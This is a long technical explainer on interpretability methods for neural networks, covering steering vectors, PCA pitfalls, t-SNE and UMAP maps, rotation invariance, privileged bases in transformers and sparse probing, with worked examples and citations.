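Differences between random pairs of unlabelled inputs already have mixed signs. Zou and colleagues compared prompts for honest and dishonest behaviour in a fixed order, so they reversed every other difference. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes reversing differences at random. *EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit for changing language models' behaviour through their activations, has a variant that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. This has the same effect because it leaves half the difference with each sign. Its other variant applies PCA directly to the differences, and would lose the concept in the example above if the PCA routine centred them.

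LAT is still in use. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls it a foundational technique, and *SwordBench* (2026) includes it among the standard linear methods in a benchmark on image representations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead uses the principal components of a set of persona vectors as coordinates for training classifiers for deception and sycophancy.

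Averaging the differences is often safer than using their first component. If e had a variance of 4 instead of 0.25, the first component would be (0, 1) even with the signs reversed at random, while the average of the original differences would still approach (1, 0) as the number of pairs grew. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) argues that PCA often fails to recover the right vector even in the idealised case where every positive activation is the negative one plus the same constant vector, which the mean difference recovers exactly. Lu and colleagues also recommend the mean difference between the default assistant's activations and the average role vector, because the first component may not correspond to the assistant in every model. In their three models, this difference and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer and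 worked equally well for interventions.

Two methods can find different directions even when those directions have similar effects on behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), a mean difference and a first principal component for sentiment in a Llama model had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (an angle of about 123 degrees). Adding either one to the activations changed the model's behaviour by a statistically equivalent amount. The paper presents this as evidence that many directions can have the same effect. Two vectors with little effect would also pass such a test, so the comparison is most informative when each vector clearly changes the behaviour.

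### Features with little variance

Researchers who interpret the leading components usually assume that features with more variance matter more to the network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption in networks where the researchers controlled how much each feature mattered. One small feed-forward network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data.

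In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues used each feature's value to predict the activations in the last layer before the output, and measured the feature's strength as the share of variance it explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Both features are present half the time, so this tenfold difference means that the activations move about three times as far when the easy feature changes as when the hard one does. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard feature larger weights.

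A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only those two components and ran the rest of the network, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

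Single-unit analysis had the same problem. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. A researcher who described each unit by its strongest association would therefore tend to miss the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features. They calculated the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's output for the chosen feature on every test input without changing its output for the other, except when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the output for the hard feature took a smaller shift, as we would expect if the activations for its two values are closer together.

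Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part comes from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature, each with its own intermediate results. Training the hard feature first and also counting the variance due to every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs eliminated the gap.

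Rarer features also explained less variance, even when the network's outputs for them were perfectly accurate. This is partly because a feature's variance depends on how often it is present. If two feature directions both have length 1, a feature present in 50% of inputs has a variance of 0.25 along its direction, and one present in 10% has a variance of 0.09. The researchers also note that the network receives more training signal for common features and learns them earlier.

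The bias towards easy features varies with architecture and training method. Among networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though shape took longest to learn. The common training method Adam, combined with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the easy feature always has more variance.

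These biases can also distort comparisons between networks. In one experiment, networks that computed only hard features resembled each other less in their representational geometry than they resembled networks that computed only easy features.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can test whether the leading components are enough by deleting the others and checking whether the network behaves the same way. But the answer can depend on the test data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this in small transformers trained to predict closing brackets in sequences such as ([]{}). The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model had to find the most recent one still open, and the test covered only pairs at least 10 positions apart.

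The researchers simplified the second layer's attention, which compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at the tokens it can draw on. One simplification projected the queries and keys onto their leading singular vectors, which are the same as principal components if the data are centred. Another replaced each query or key with the centre of its nearest cluster. A third, which used no data, directed all the attention to the token with the highest score.

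With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. Even a simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12 on some sequences that the original got right. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

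The third simplification matched the original closely except on the deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Constructing it without data therefore did not guarantee that it would be faithful on new data.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models, which they trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest for tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. After they reduced one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16, the model still predicted 75% of the repeated words that the original had predicted correctly in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because surrounding text also helps to predict brackets in real code.

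They suggest two explanations. The components came from familiar inputs, so they may have omitted directions that matter only for unfamiliar ones, in which case adding unfamiliar inputs to the PCA would help. Or the important features may have been in the original data but had little variance, like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, in which case more data would not necessarily help.

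### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce patterns that look meaningful but come mainly from neighbouring inputs having similar activations. Suppose the inputs have a natural order, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Apart from a change of scale, their scores on each component are an eigenvector of the matrix of inner products between the rows. Let each row have an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its neighbours and 0 with all other rows. If we multiply this matrix by a wave whose value at input t is cos(θt), the result at t is

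cos(θt) + 0.5 cos(θ(t − 1)) + 0.5 cos(θ(t + 1)) = (1 + cos θ) cos(θt)

This is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so waves are eigenvectors, apart from corrections for centring and for the two ends of the sequence. The slowest waves have the most variance. The scores on the first component follow roughly half a wave and those on the second a full wave, so plotting them against each other gives an arch.

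The effect is stronger when similarity extends over a longer range. In a long random walk through a space with many dimensions, the first component explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Both components are waves, even though the steps are independent and the walk has no repeating pattern.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, considered this possibility when they trained networks to predict the properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors that represented these numbers formed a helix in the first three components. The researchers set all but the leading components to zero and found that relatively few were enough to keep most of the network's accuracy. They also looked for structure that noise would not be expected to produce, and found that one component separated even numbers of protons from odd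 ones.

The first check shows that the network uses the leading components, but not that their wave shape matters, since smooth activations could be useful in themselves. The even–odd split is better evidence against an artefact. A wave that alternates from one number to the next has θ = π, so its variance in the calculation above is 1 + cos π = 0. Smoothness alone would therefore make this pattern the weakest. The split also has a physical basis, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, which affects a nucleus's stability.

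Kitouni and colleagues also changed the helix and measured the effect on predicted binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. Stretching the helix raised the predictions by a roughly constant amount per particle, and widening it sharpened the arcs in a plot of the predictions. Doubling the number of turns doubled the number of arcs. These interventions are stronger evidence than the PCA plot that the network uses the helix. But a network trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, arranged the numbers along a continuous curve with no helix and had broadly similar accuracy. The helix therefore partly reflects the training method, and a network can solve the task without it.

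## Neighbour maps: t-SNE and UMAP

A plot of the first two principal components can place two groups of inputs on top of each other if the groups differ mainly in other directions. Neighbour maps are designed to keep each input close to its nearest neighbours in the full activation space, rather than to preserve every distance. The two most common methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both usually give each row of the activation matrix a position on a page.

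### How t-SNE draws a map

As van der Maaten and Hinton describe it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), the method first turns distances into probabilities. For each row xᵢ, it gives every other row xⱼ a probability of being its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every row except xᵢ, so the probabilities for each row add up to 1. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing a number, the perplexity. The program adjusts each σᵢ until 2^H equals the perplexity, where H is the entropy of that row's probabilities in bits. A row that gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 30, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get substantial probability. Typical values are between 5 and 50. Rows in dense regions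 get smaller widths than rows in sparse regions, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size on the map.

The program combines the probabilities in both directions into one number per pair, where n is the number of rows:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n

It then measures similarity between positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the map with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

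where the sum covers all pairs of different points. The curve is different because a plane has too little room. Ten dimensions can hold 11 points that are all equally far apart, but a plane can hold only three. If the map shows small distances accurately, it has to place moderately distant points much too far away. A bell-shaped curve would then pull these points back and crush the clusters together. The curve used here has a heavier tail, which means that it falls more slowly. The bell curve exp(−d²) drops to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1, but 1/(1 + d²) reaches 1% only at about 10. Dissimilar points can therefore sit far apart, which leaves gaps between clusters.

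Finally, the program moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Two points attract each other if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. The loss penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together, so true neighbours usually end up together, but unrelated points can too. The search starts from random positions and stops at a local minimum, so different runs can give different maps. To help clusters form, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 steps, which they call early exaggeration.

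A t-SNE map of 6,000 handwritten digits separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using the labels. Another version used all 60,000 digits to compute the similarities. Classifying each digit by its nearest neighbour on that map gave an error of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions.

Leland McInnes and others introduced UMAP in *UMAP* (2018). It first links each row to its k nearest neighbours, where k plays much the same role as perplexity. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how much farther away the neighbour is than the nearest one. UMAP then arranges the points so that the links on the map have similar weights. As *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) explains, it does this by minimising a cross-entropy, which also penalises placing unlinked points close together. To save time, UMAP checks only a sample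 of the unlinked pairs, a shortcut that Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray discuss in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021). *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and better at preserving large-scale structure.

### Eight combinations in seven places

Suppose each feature in the three-feature example is either on or off. The eight combinations occupy only seven points, because A, B and C together cancel to (0, 0), the same point as no features. The other six combinations are the corners of a regular hexagon around that point, with single features alternating with pairs. Each corner is 1 unit from the centre and from its two neighbouring corners.

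With some noise and plenty of inputs at every place, t-SNE would show seven islands, but with fewer inputs it might not. If each feature is present in 10% of 1,000 inputs, we would expect about 730 inputs at the centre, 81 at each single-feature corner and 9 at each two-feature corner. An input with both A and C then shares its corner with only 8 others. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE also has to count inputs from elsewhere as its neighbours, mostly from the centre, so its island may merge with the large one there.

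Even a map with seven clearly separated clusters would not show that three features produced them. In activation space, turning on A moves an input by A's direction, (0.5, 0.87), whether it starts at the centre or at C. t-SNE preserves neighbours but not the length or direction of moves, so these two moves can look different on the map. From the map, a reader might reasonably conclude that the layer sorts its inputs into seven categories.

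Even the exact positions in activation space would not be enough to distinguish single features from pairs. Three features with directions −A, −B and −C would occupy the same seven places, with singles and pairs swapped. To tell the two sets of features apart, we need to know how often each combination occurs. If features are rare, the corners with 81 inputs are probably single features and those with 9 are probably pairs.

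### Activation atlases

Researchers can also combine neighbour maps with methods for single units. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded a layer's activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors in a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. Then they synthesised an image for each average, as one would for a single unit, and placed it in its cell to make a map of the layer's activations.

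In a middle layer, animal heads occupied one corner of the atlas. Fur, legs and feet were below them, followed by bare ground, beaches and water. Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the atlas, such as one from a single person to a crowd. They drew these paths on the flat map and warned that they did not know how the paths ran in the original space.

Carter and colleagues' best evidence came from an experiment inspired by the atlas. When they compared the activations that contributed to "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture resembled both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, the network classified it as a baseball. They tested ten such patches for various pairs of classes on 1,000 images each,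 with patches of random noise for comparison. The chosen patches changed the classification to the intended class about 40% of the time. They call the detectors behind these effects "multi-use" features. The baseball detector may respond to a single visual pattern that baseballs and shark mouths share, so it is not a clear case of polysemanticity.

Averaging within a cell can produce a misleading image. If a cell contained equal numbers of inputs with only A and only C, their average would be (0.5, 0), a vector that no input produces. It points in the same direction as the vector for A and C together, so the synthesised image would show both features in one scene even if they never occurred together. Changing the cell size changes which vectors are averaged, and Carter and colleagues found that a poor choice could hide important features. They also note that an atlas loses the way activations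 combine, which the map of seven islands also loses.

### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers also draw maps of the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Each point represents a feature's direction rather than an input. Two points are close if their features have similar directions, but those features may not occur in the same inputs.

These maps can help researchers decide where to look. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used UMAP to compare the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one layer of GPT-2. One region, where many features responded to tokens late in the text, contained 91 features from one kind and 18 from the other. This suggests that the second kind learned fewer features for position, but the paper notes that it could have more of them elsewhere on the map.

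The choice of distance measure also affects the map. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) mapped the features of a dictionary designed to find symmetries in Inception-V1. The clusters largely matched families of features that earlier researchers had proposed, while the map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had much fuzzier boundaries. But the two maps used different distance measures, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the dictionaries.

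If feature directions are nearly perpendicular, a map may have little to show. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models of gene activity in single cells, and its maps of feature directions were shapeless clouds. The average cosine similarity between directions was 0.0007, and directions within the same module were barely more similar than directions in different modules. The paper calls this a geometric signature of superposition, because 4,608 features fit into 1,152 dimensions. However, random directions would also have an average cosine similarity near zero, and researchers choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder before training it.

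*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, treats scattered features on related topics as a sign of stronger superposition. This inference is unsafe. In the three-feature example, the directions A, B and C are equally far apart, so a map of them is an equilateral triangle. Three perpendicular features in a layer with three units are also equally far apart and would give the same triangle without any superposition.

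### When clusters in the data appear on the map

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE with early exaggeration will very probably show every cluster if the clusters are roughly round, well separated and not too unequal in size. A cluster counts as shown if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster. The separation can be fairly small for round Gaussian clusters. In 10,000 dimensions, points lie about 100 from their cluster's centre, but the centres need to be only on the order of 10 apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

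Real data may not meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked seven datasets with known clusters, including two standard t-SNE benchmarks, and none met the conditions. t-SNE can still work without the guarantee, but they also found five real datasets whose clusters it did not show. Changing the perplexity did not help on the three smallest. Better search algorithms usually reduced the divergence further without making the clusters any clearer, while another mapping method showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher divergence. The clusters were therefore missing because of what t-SNE minimises.

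### The same map from different data

Under the guarantee, certain clusters in the data will appear on the map. Readers usually want to reason in the other direction, from islands on the map to clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers cannot infer the strength of the clusters this way. For any clustered dataset, another dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps.

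This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance has no effect on t-SNE. It multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. The entropy also stays the same, so the program chooses the same widths σᵢ.

Suppose that any two points in the same cluster are 1 apart and any two points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. If we add 1,000 to both squared distances, the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters have almost disappeared, but the map is the same. We can construct such data by moving each point the same distance along its own extra dimension, which adds the same amount to every squared distance. Independent noise in many dimensions has roughly this effect, so this property can help researchers see clusters in noisy data.

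Bergam and colleagues altered measurements from 2,638 cells so that all the cells were almost equally far apart, but each cell's neighbours stayed in the same order from nearest to farthest. The t-SNE maps of the original and altered data were hard to tell apart.

The same property means that tiny changes in the data can produce a completely different map. If a large constant is added to all the squared distances in any two datasets with the same number of points, and the distances are then rescaled, the points in both become nearly equidistant. The two datasets are then nearly identical, but each keeps its original map. Bergam and colleagues changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the changes. They chose the changes deliberately, so this does not show that every small change has a large effect.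 Nearly perpendicular feature directions of equal length are also nearly equidistant, which is another reason to be cautious about maps of sparse autoencoder features.

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one more at the overall average. With so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every point and the two clusters disappeared from the map. It hardly changed a plot of the first two principal components.

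t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest of the map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). This is because t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away the neighbours are, so every point keeps at least half the average share of the total similarity. An outlier placed too far away on the map would have less similarity than that share, and the other points would pull it back. In a sample of financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, principal component analysis kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others.

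UMAP has similar problems, although the evidence is experimental. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, it also produced similar clusters for the original and disguised cell data, was unstable on nearly equidistant points, and failed to show outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters. It was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point.

### Checking a map

A reader should first ask for distances in the original space. One common summary is the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

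(b − a)/max(a, b)

In the example with distances of 1 and 3, adding the constant lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.004. Rerunning t-SNE with other random starts or perplexities would not reveal this difference, because the two datasets have the same possible maps at every perplexity.

Repeated runs can still reveal islands that depend on chance or on one setting. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), Gan, Zikry and Allen repeatedly added a little noise to tabular datasets and checked whether each point kept the same nearest neighbours after dimension reduction. For most methods and datasets, including t-SNE and UMAP, the neighbours were not very stable. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. In one breast cancer dataset, clusters in the reduced space were moderately stable under resampling but did not match the known classes at all. Researchers should also vary any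 principal component analysis they apply before making the map, since it can remove a low-variance feature entirely.

Testing a cluster on held-out inputs is harder, because standard t-SNE can't place a new input on an existing map. The researcher has to turn the cluster into a rule in activation space, such as being closer to this cluster's average than to any other cluster's, and check whether new inputs that satisfy the rule have the expected property. Even if they do, the network may not use the difference between the clusters. To find out, the researcher has to intervene by shifting activations from one cluster towards another or by changing the input, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

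## What the geometry of a layer reveals about its units

Principal component analysis and neighbour maps both start from the rows of the activation matrix. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the tuning of all the units determines a layer's representational geometry, but that different tunings can produce the same geometry. A researcher who finds a clear pattern in the rows therefore cannot safely draw conclusions about the units from it, such as that the layer has a unit for each cluster.

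### From tuning to distances, but not back

Let fᵢ(s) be the activation of unit *i* for input s. In a layer with d units, the distance between inputs s and t is

√[(f₁(s) − f₁(t))² + … + (f_d(s) − f_d(t))²]

so we can calculate every distance if we know how every unit responds. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with units tuned to the orientation of a line, each with a bell-shaped tuning curve around a preferred angle. If the curves are narrow, lines 30 degrees apart may activate completely different units, which puts them as far apart in activation space as lines 90 degrees apart. If the curves are wide, lines 30 degrees apart activate many of the same units and are much closer together than lines 90 degrees apart.

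We can't work backwards from the distances to the tuning, because a rotation changes the tuning and keeps the distances. If we multiply every activation vector by a rotation matrix Q, the squared distance between x and y becomes

(Qx − Qy)ᵀ(Qx − Qy) = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ(x − y)

since QᵀQ is the identity matrix. But each unit's new activation is a weighted sum of the old activations of all the units, so its tuning can be completely different.

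A linear readout works equally well before and after the rotation, because we can rotate its weights too: (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that we can't tell from the distances whether a few selective units carry a piece of information or many units share it.

### The three-feature example, rotated

Rotating the layer in the three-feature example by 30 degrees gives these activations for inputs with a single feature:

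| Feature | Unit 1, original | Unit 2, original | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |

In the original layer, unit 1 responds positively to both A and C. In the rotated layer, it responds positively only to C, and unit 2 responds positively only to A. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate each unit most would call both rotated units monosemantic. Yet the rotation does not change the superposition, because three features still share two dimensions, their directions still meet at 120 degrees, and any two of the three inputs are still 1.73 apart.

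The lower ends of the columns show that the rotated units aren't monosemantic, since both respond negatively to B. No rotation can fix this, because the three feature directions add up to zero. A unit's responses to A, B and C therefore also add up to zero, so a unit that responds to one of them must respond to at least one other.

By contrast, when features are orthogonal, polysemanticity depends entirely on the choice of axes. For example, the features P = (0.71, 0.71) and Q = (−0.71, 0.71) from the first section both activate unit 2, but rotating that layer by 45 degrees gives each its own unit.

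### Comparing layers without comparing units

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or a network and a brain region, represent the same inputs in similar ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs for each system and measures how well the two tables agree. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products between rows instead. In its linear form, if X and Y are the two activation matrices with their average rows subtracted, it is

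CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one matrix's squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, so that Y = XQ, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and the score is 1. RSA can't distinguish the two layers either, because their tables of distances are identical.

Ignoring rotations is often useful because it lets researchers compare two animals whose neurons can't be matched one to one. But a high similarity score doesn't mean that the units of two networks respond to the same things.

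*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) developed a measure that does depend on the units. For two layers of equal size, it pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other to maximize the average correlation between partners. On the three single-feature inputs, the best pairing between the two versions of the three-feature layer gives an average correlation of 0.87, while CKA gives 1.

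If the layers differ in size, a unit can divide its weight among several partners. Every unit in a layer has the same total weight, so units that match poorly still count toward the score. Letting each unit choose its best partner would be misleading. Khosla and Williams describe two small networks whose units are uncorrelated, and a larger one that contains the tuning curves of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly if units choose their best partners, but the score is 50% under Khosla and Williams's method.

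### Why a network might prefer some axes

A common argument for ignoring rotations is that the next layer's weights can undo them. As Khosla and Williams observe, this overlooks the nonlinearity between the layers, which acts on each unit separately. We can see the effect by applying a ReLU to both versions of the three-feature layer:

| Distance after the ReLU | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
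| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to C | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.87 |

All these distances were 1.73 before the ReLU. Afterwards, the inputs are at least as far apart in the rotated version as in the original, and A and C are at right angles. A network that needed to distinguish A from C could therefore benefit from the rotated axes. The ReLU also restricts which axes are possible, because its outputs can't be negative and most rotations would make some of them negative.

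If particular axes are useful, separately trained networks might learn similar ones. Khosla and Williams tested this on convolutional image classifiers. They applied a random rotation to one network's activations in small steps and measured after each step how well its units matched those of another network. The match was best in the original axes and declined steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotating arbitrary axes should make no systematic difference. The decline occurred in both early and late layers, and for pairs of networks that differed in their random starting weights, their architecture or their training images.

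The networks' axes are therefore more alike than expected by chance, but far from identical. Shared axes also aren't necessarily monosemantic, since two networks can learn the same mixture of features. The experiment doesn't show why the axes agree. Networks with similar geometry might develop similar units just because a ReLU favours sparse, non-negative activations.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report in their conference abstract that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas than other axes would.

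The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison with the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with functional MRI recordings from three human visual pathways. When they used linear regression to predict brain activity from a network, all the models and pathways had about the same scores. When they matched units instead, convolutional networks resembled the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, more than transformers did. All the models matched that pathway better than the other two. These results are closer to what neuroscientists would expect, though agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a measure is right. Functional MRI measures small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so the network units were matched to these volumes rather than to single neurons.

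### Preferred axes in the residual stream

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though in theory the stream has no privileged basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values for at least some tokens. If features pointed in random directions, large ones would be spread across many coordinates, so these outliers suggest that the axes aren't arbitrary.

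Kurtosis can detect outlier coordinates without a chosen threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features have random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Outliers raise it sharply. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. In the trained model, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

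They then looked for the cause of the outliers by elimination. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against that explanation.

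The most informative experiment in "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" used a model trained with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The rotation separates the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers' weights are stored, without limiting what the network can compute. The model performed as well as the original. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution, but outliers like the original model's appeared when the same activations were measured along the layers' axes. The paper provisionally attributes them to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

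Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, starting with the first step. Suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, along the line through (3, 1), whichever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each coordinate of the gradient by its size, so it moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam's step also lies along that axis, which is the direction (3, 1) in the original coordinates.

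Later work supports the suspicion about Adam raised in *Privileged Bases*, which did not test it directly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before calculating Adam's running averages. Training with it greatly reduced the kurtosis and effectively eliminated the outliers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after a random rotation of the entire parameter space, with a smaller drop if the rotation stays within each layer.

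The scores in an attention head depend only on the product of its query and key weights, so rotating both sets of weights together doesn't change what the head computes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained two copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. Under gradient descent, the copies kept computing the same function, apart from rounding errors. They diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

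This evidence means that we can't infer from a transformer's design alone that the coordinates of its residual stream are arbitrary. It doesn't show that individual coordinates have readable meanings. A basis can be privileged because of a side effect of training, and most coordinates in the 200-million-parameter model were not outliers.

### Decoding without the selective cells

Single-unit and population results don't fully determine each other, so some experiments test both levels together. One approach is to exclude the selective units and check whether the rest still carry the information. According to Hu and colleagues, Mattia Rigotti and others did this in a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, and could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.

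Weak selectivity can produce such a result when it adds up across many neurons. Suppose a neuron's average activity differs between two tasks by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The best threshold on this neuron identifies the task only 52% of the time. With 1,000 such neurons and independent noise, the best threshold on their sum is correct 94% of the time. Excluding every neuron with a noticeable preference would not remove these neurons from the data.

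Information can also be present only in combinations of units. Suppose one unit is active when exactly one of two variables, T and U, is present, and another is active when U is present. If all four combinations of T and U are equally common, each unit is active half the time whether or not T is present, so neither is selective for T. But T is present exactly when only one of the two units is active.

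In this case, a nonlinear decoder can classify all four combinations correctly, but a linear readout can't, because if neither unit's average depends on T, no weighted sum of the two units has an average that depends on T. So when researchers report that a population still carries a variable, we also need to know how they decoded it and whether later parts of the system could decode it the same way.

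### Probes with a limited number of units

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. A probe that can use every unit tests the whole population, while a probe limited to one unit tests that unit alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to k neurons and reduced k from 256 to 1, keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining the probe at each step. They tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

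Suppose each feature in the three-feature example is independently present in 10% of inputs, and we want to detect A. In the original layer, the best single unit is unit 2, whose activation is 0.87 when A is present without C. When both are present, they cancel out, so a one-unit probe detects A in 90% of the inputs that contain it. A two-unit probe detects it in 99%, missing only the inputs that contain all three features. Neither probe has false positives.

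In the rotated layer, unit 2 lies along A's direction, so a one-unit probe also detects 99%. The two layers have the same amount of superposition, so an excellent result at k = 1 doesn't rule it out. The difference between the results at k = 1 and k = 2 measures how well the feature lines up with a unit.

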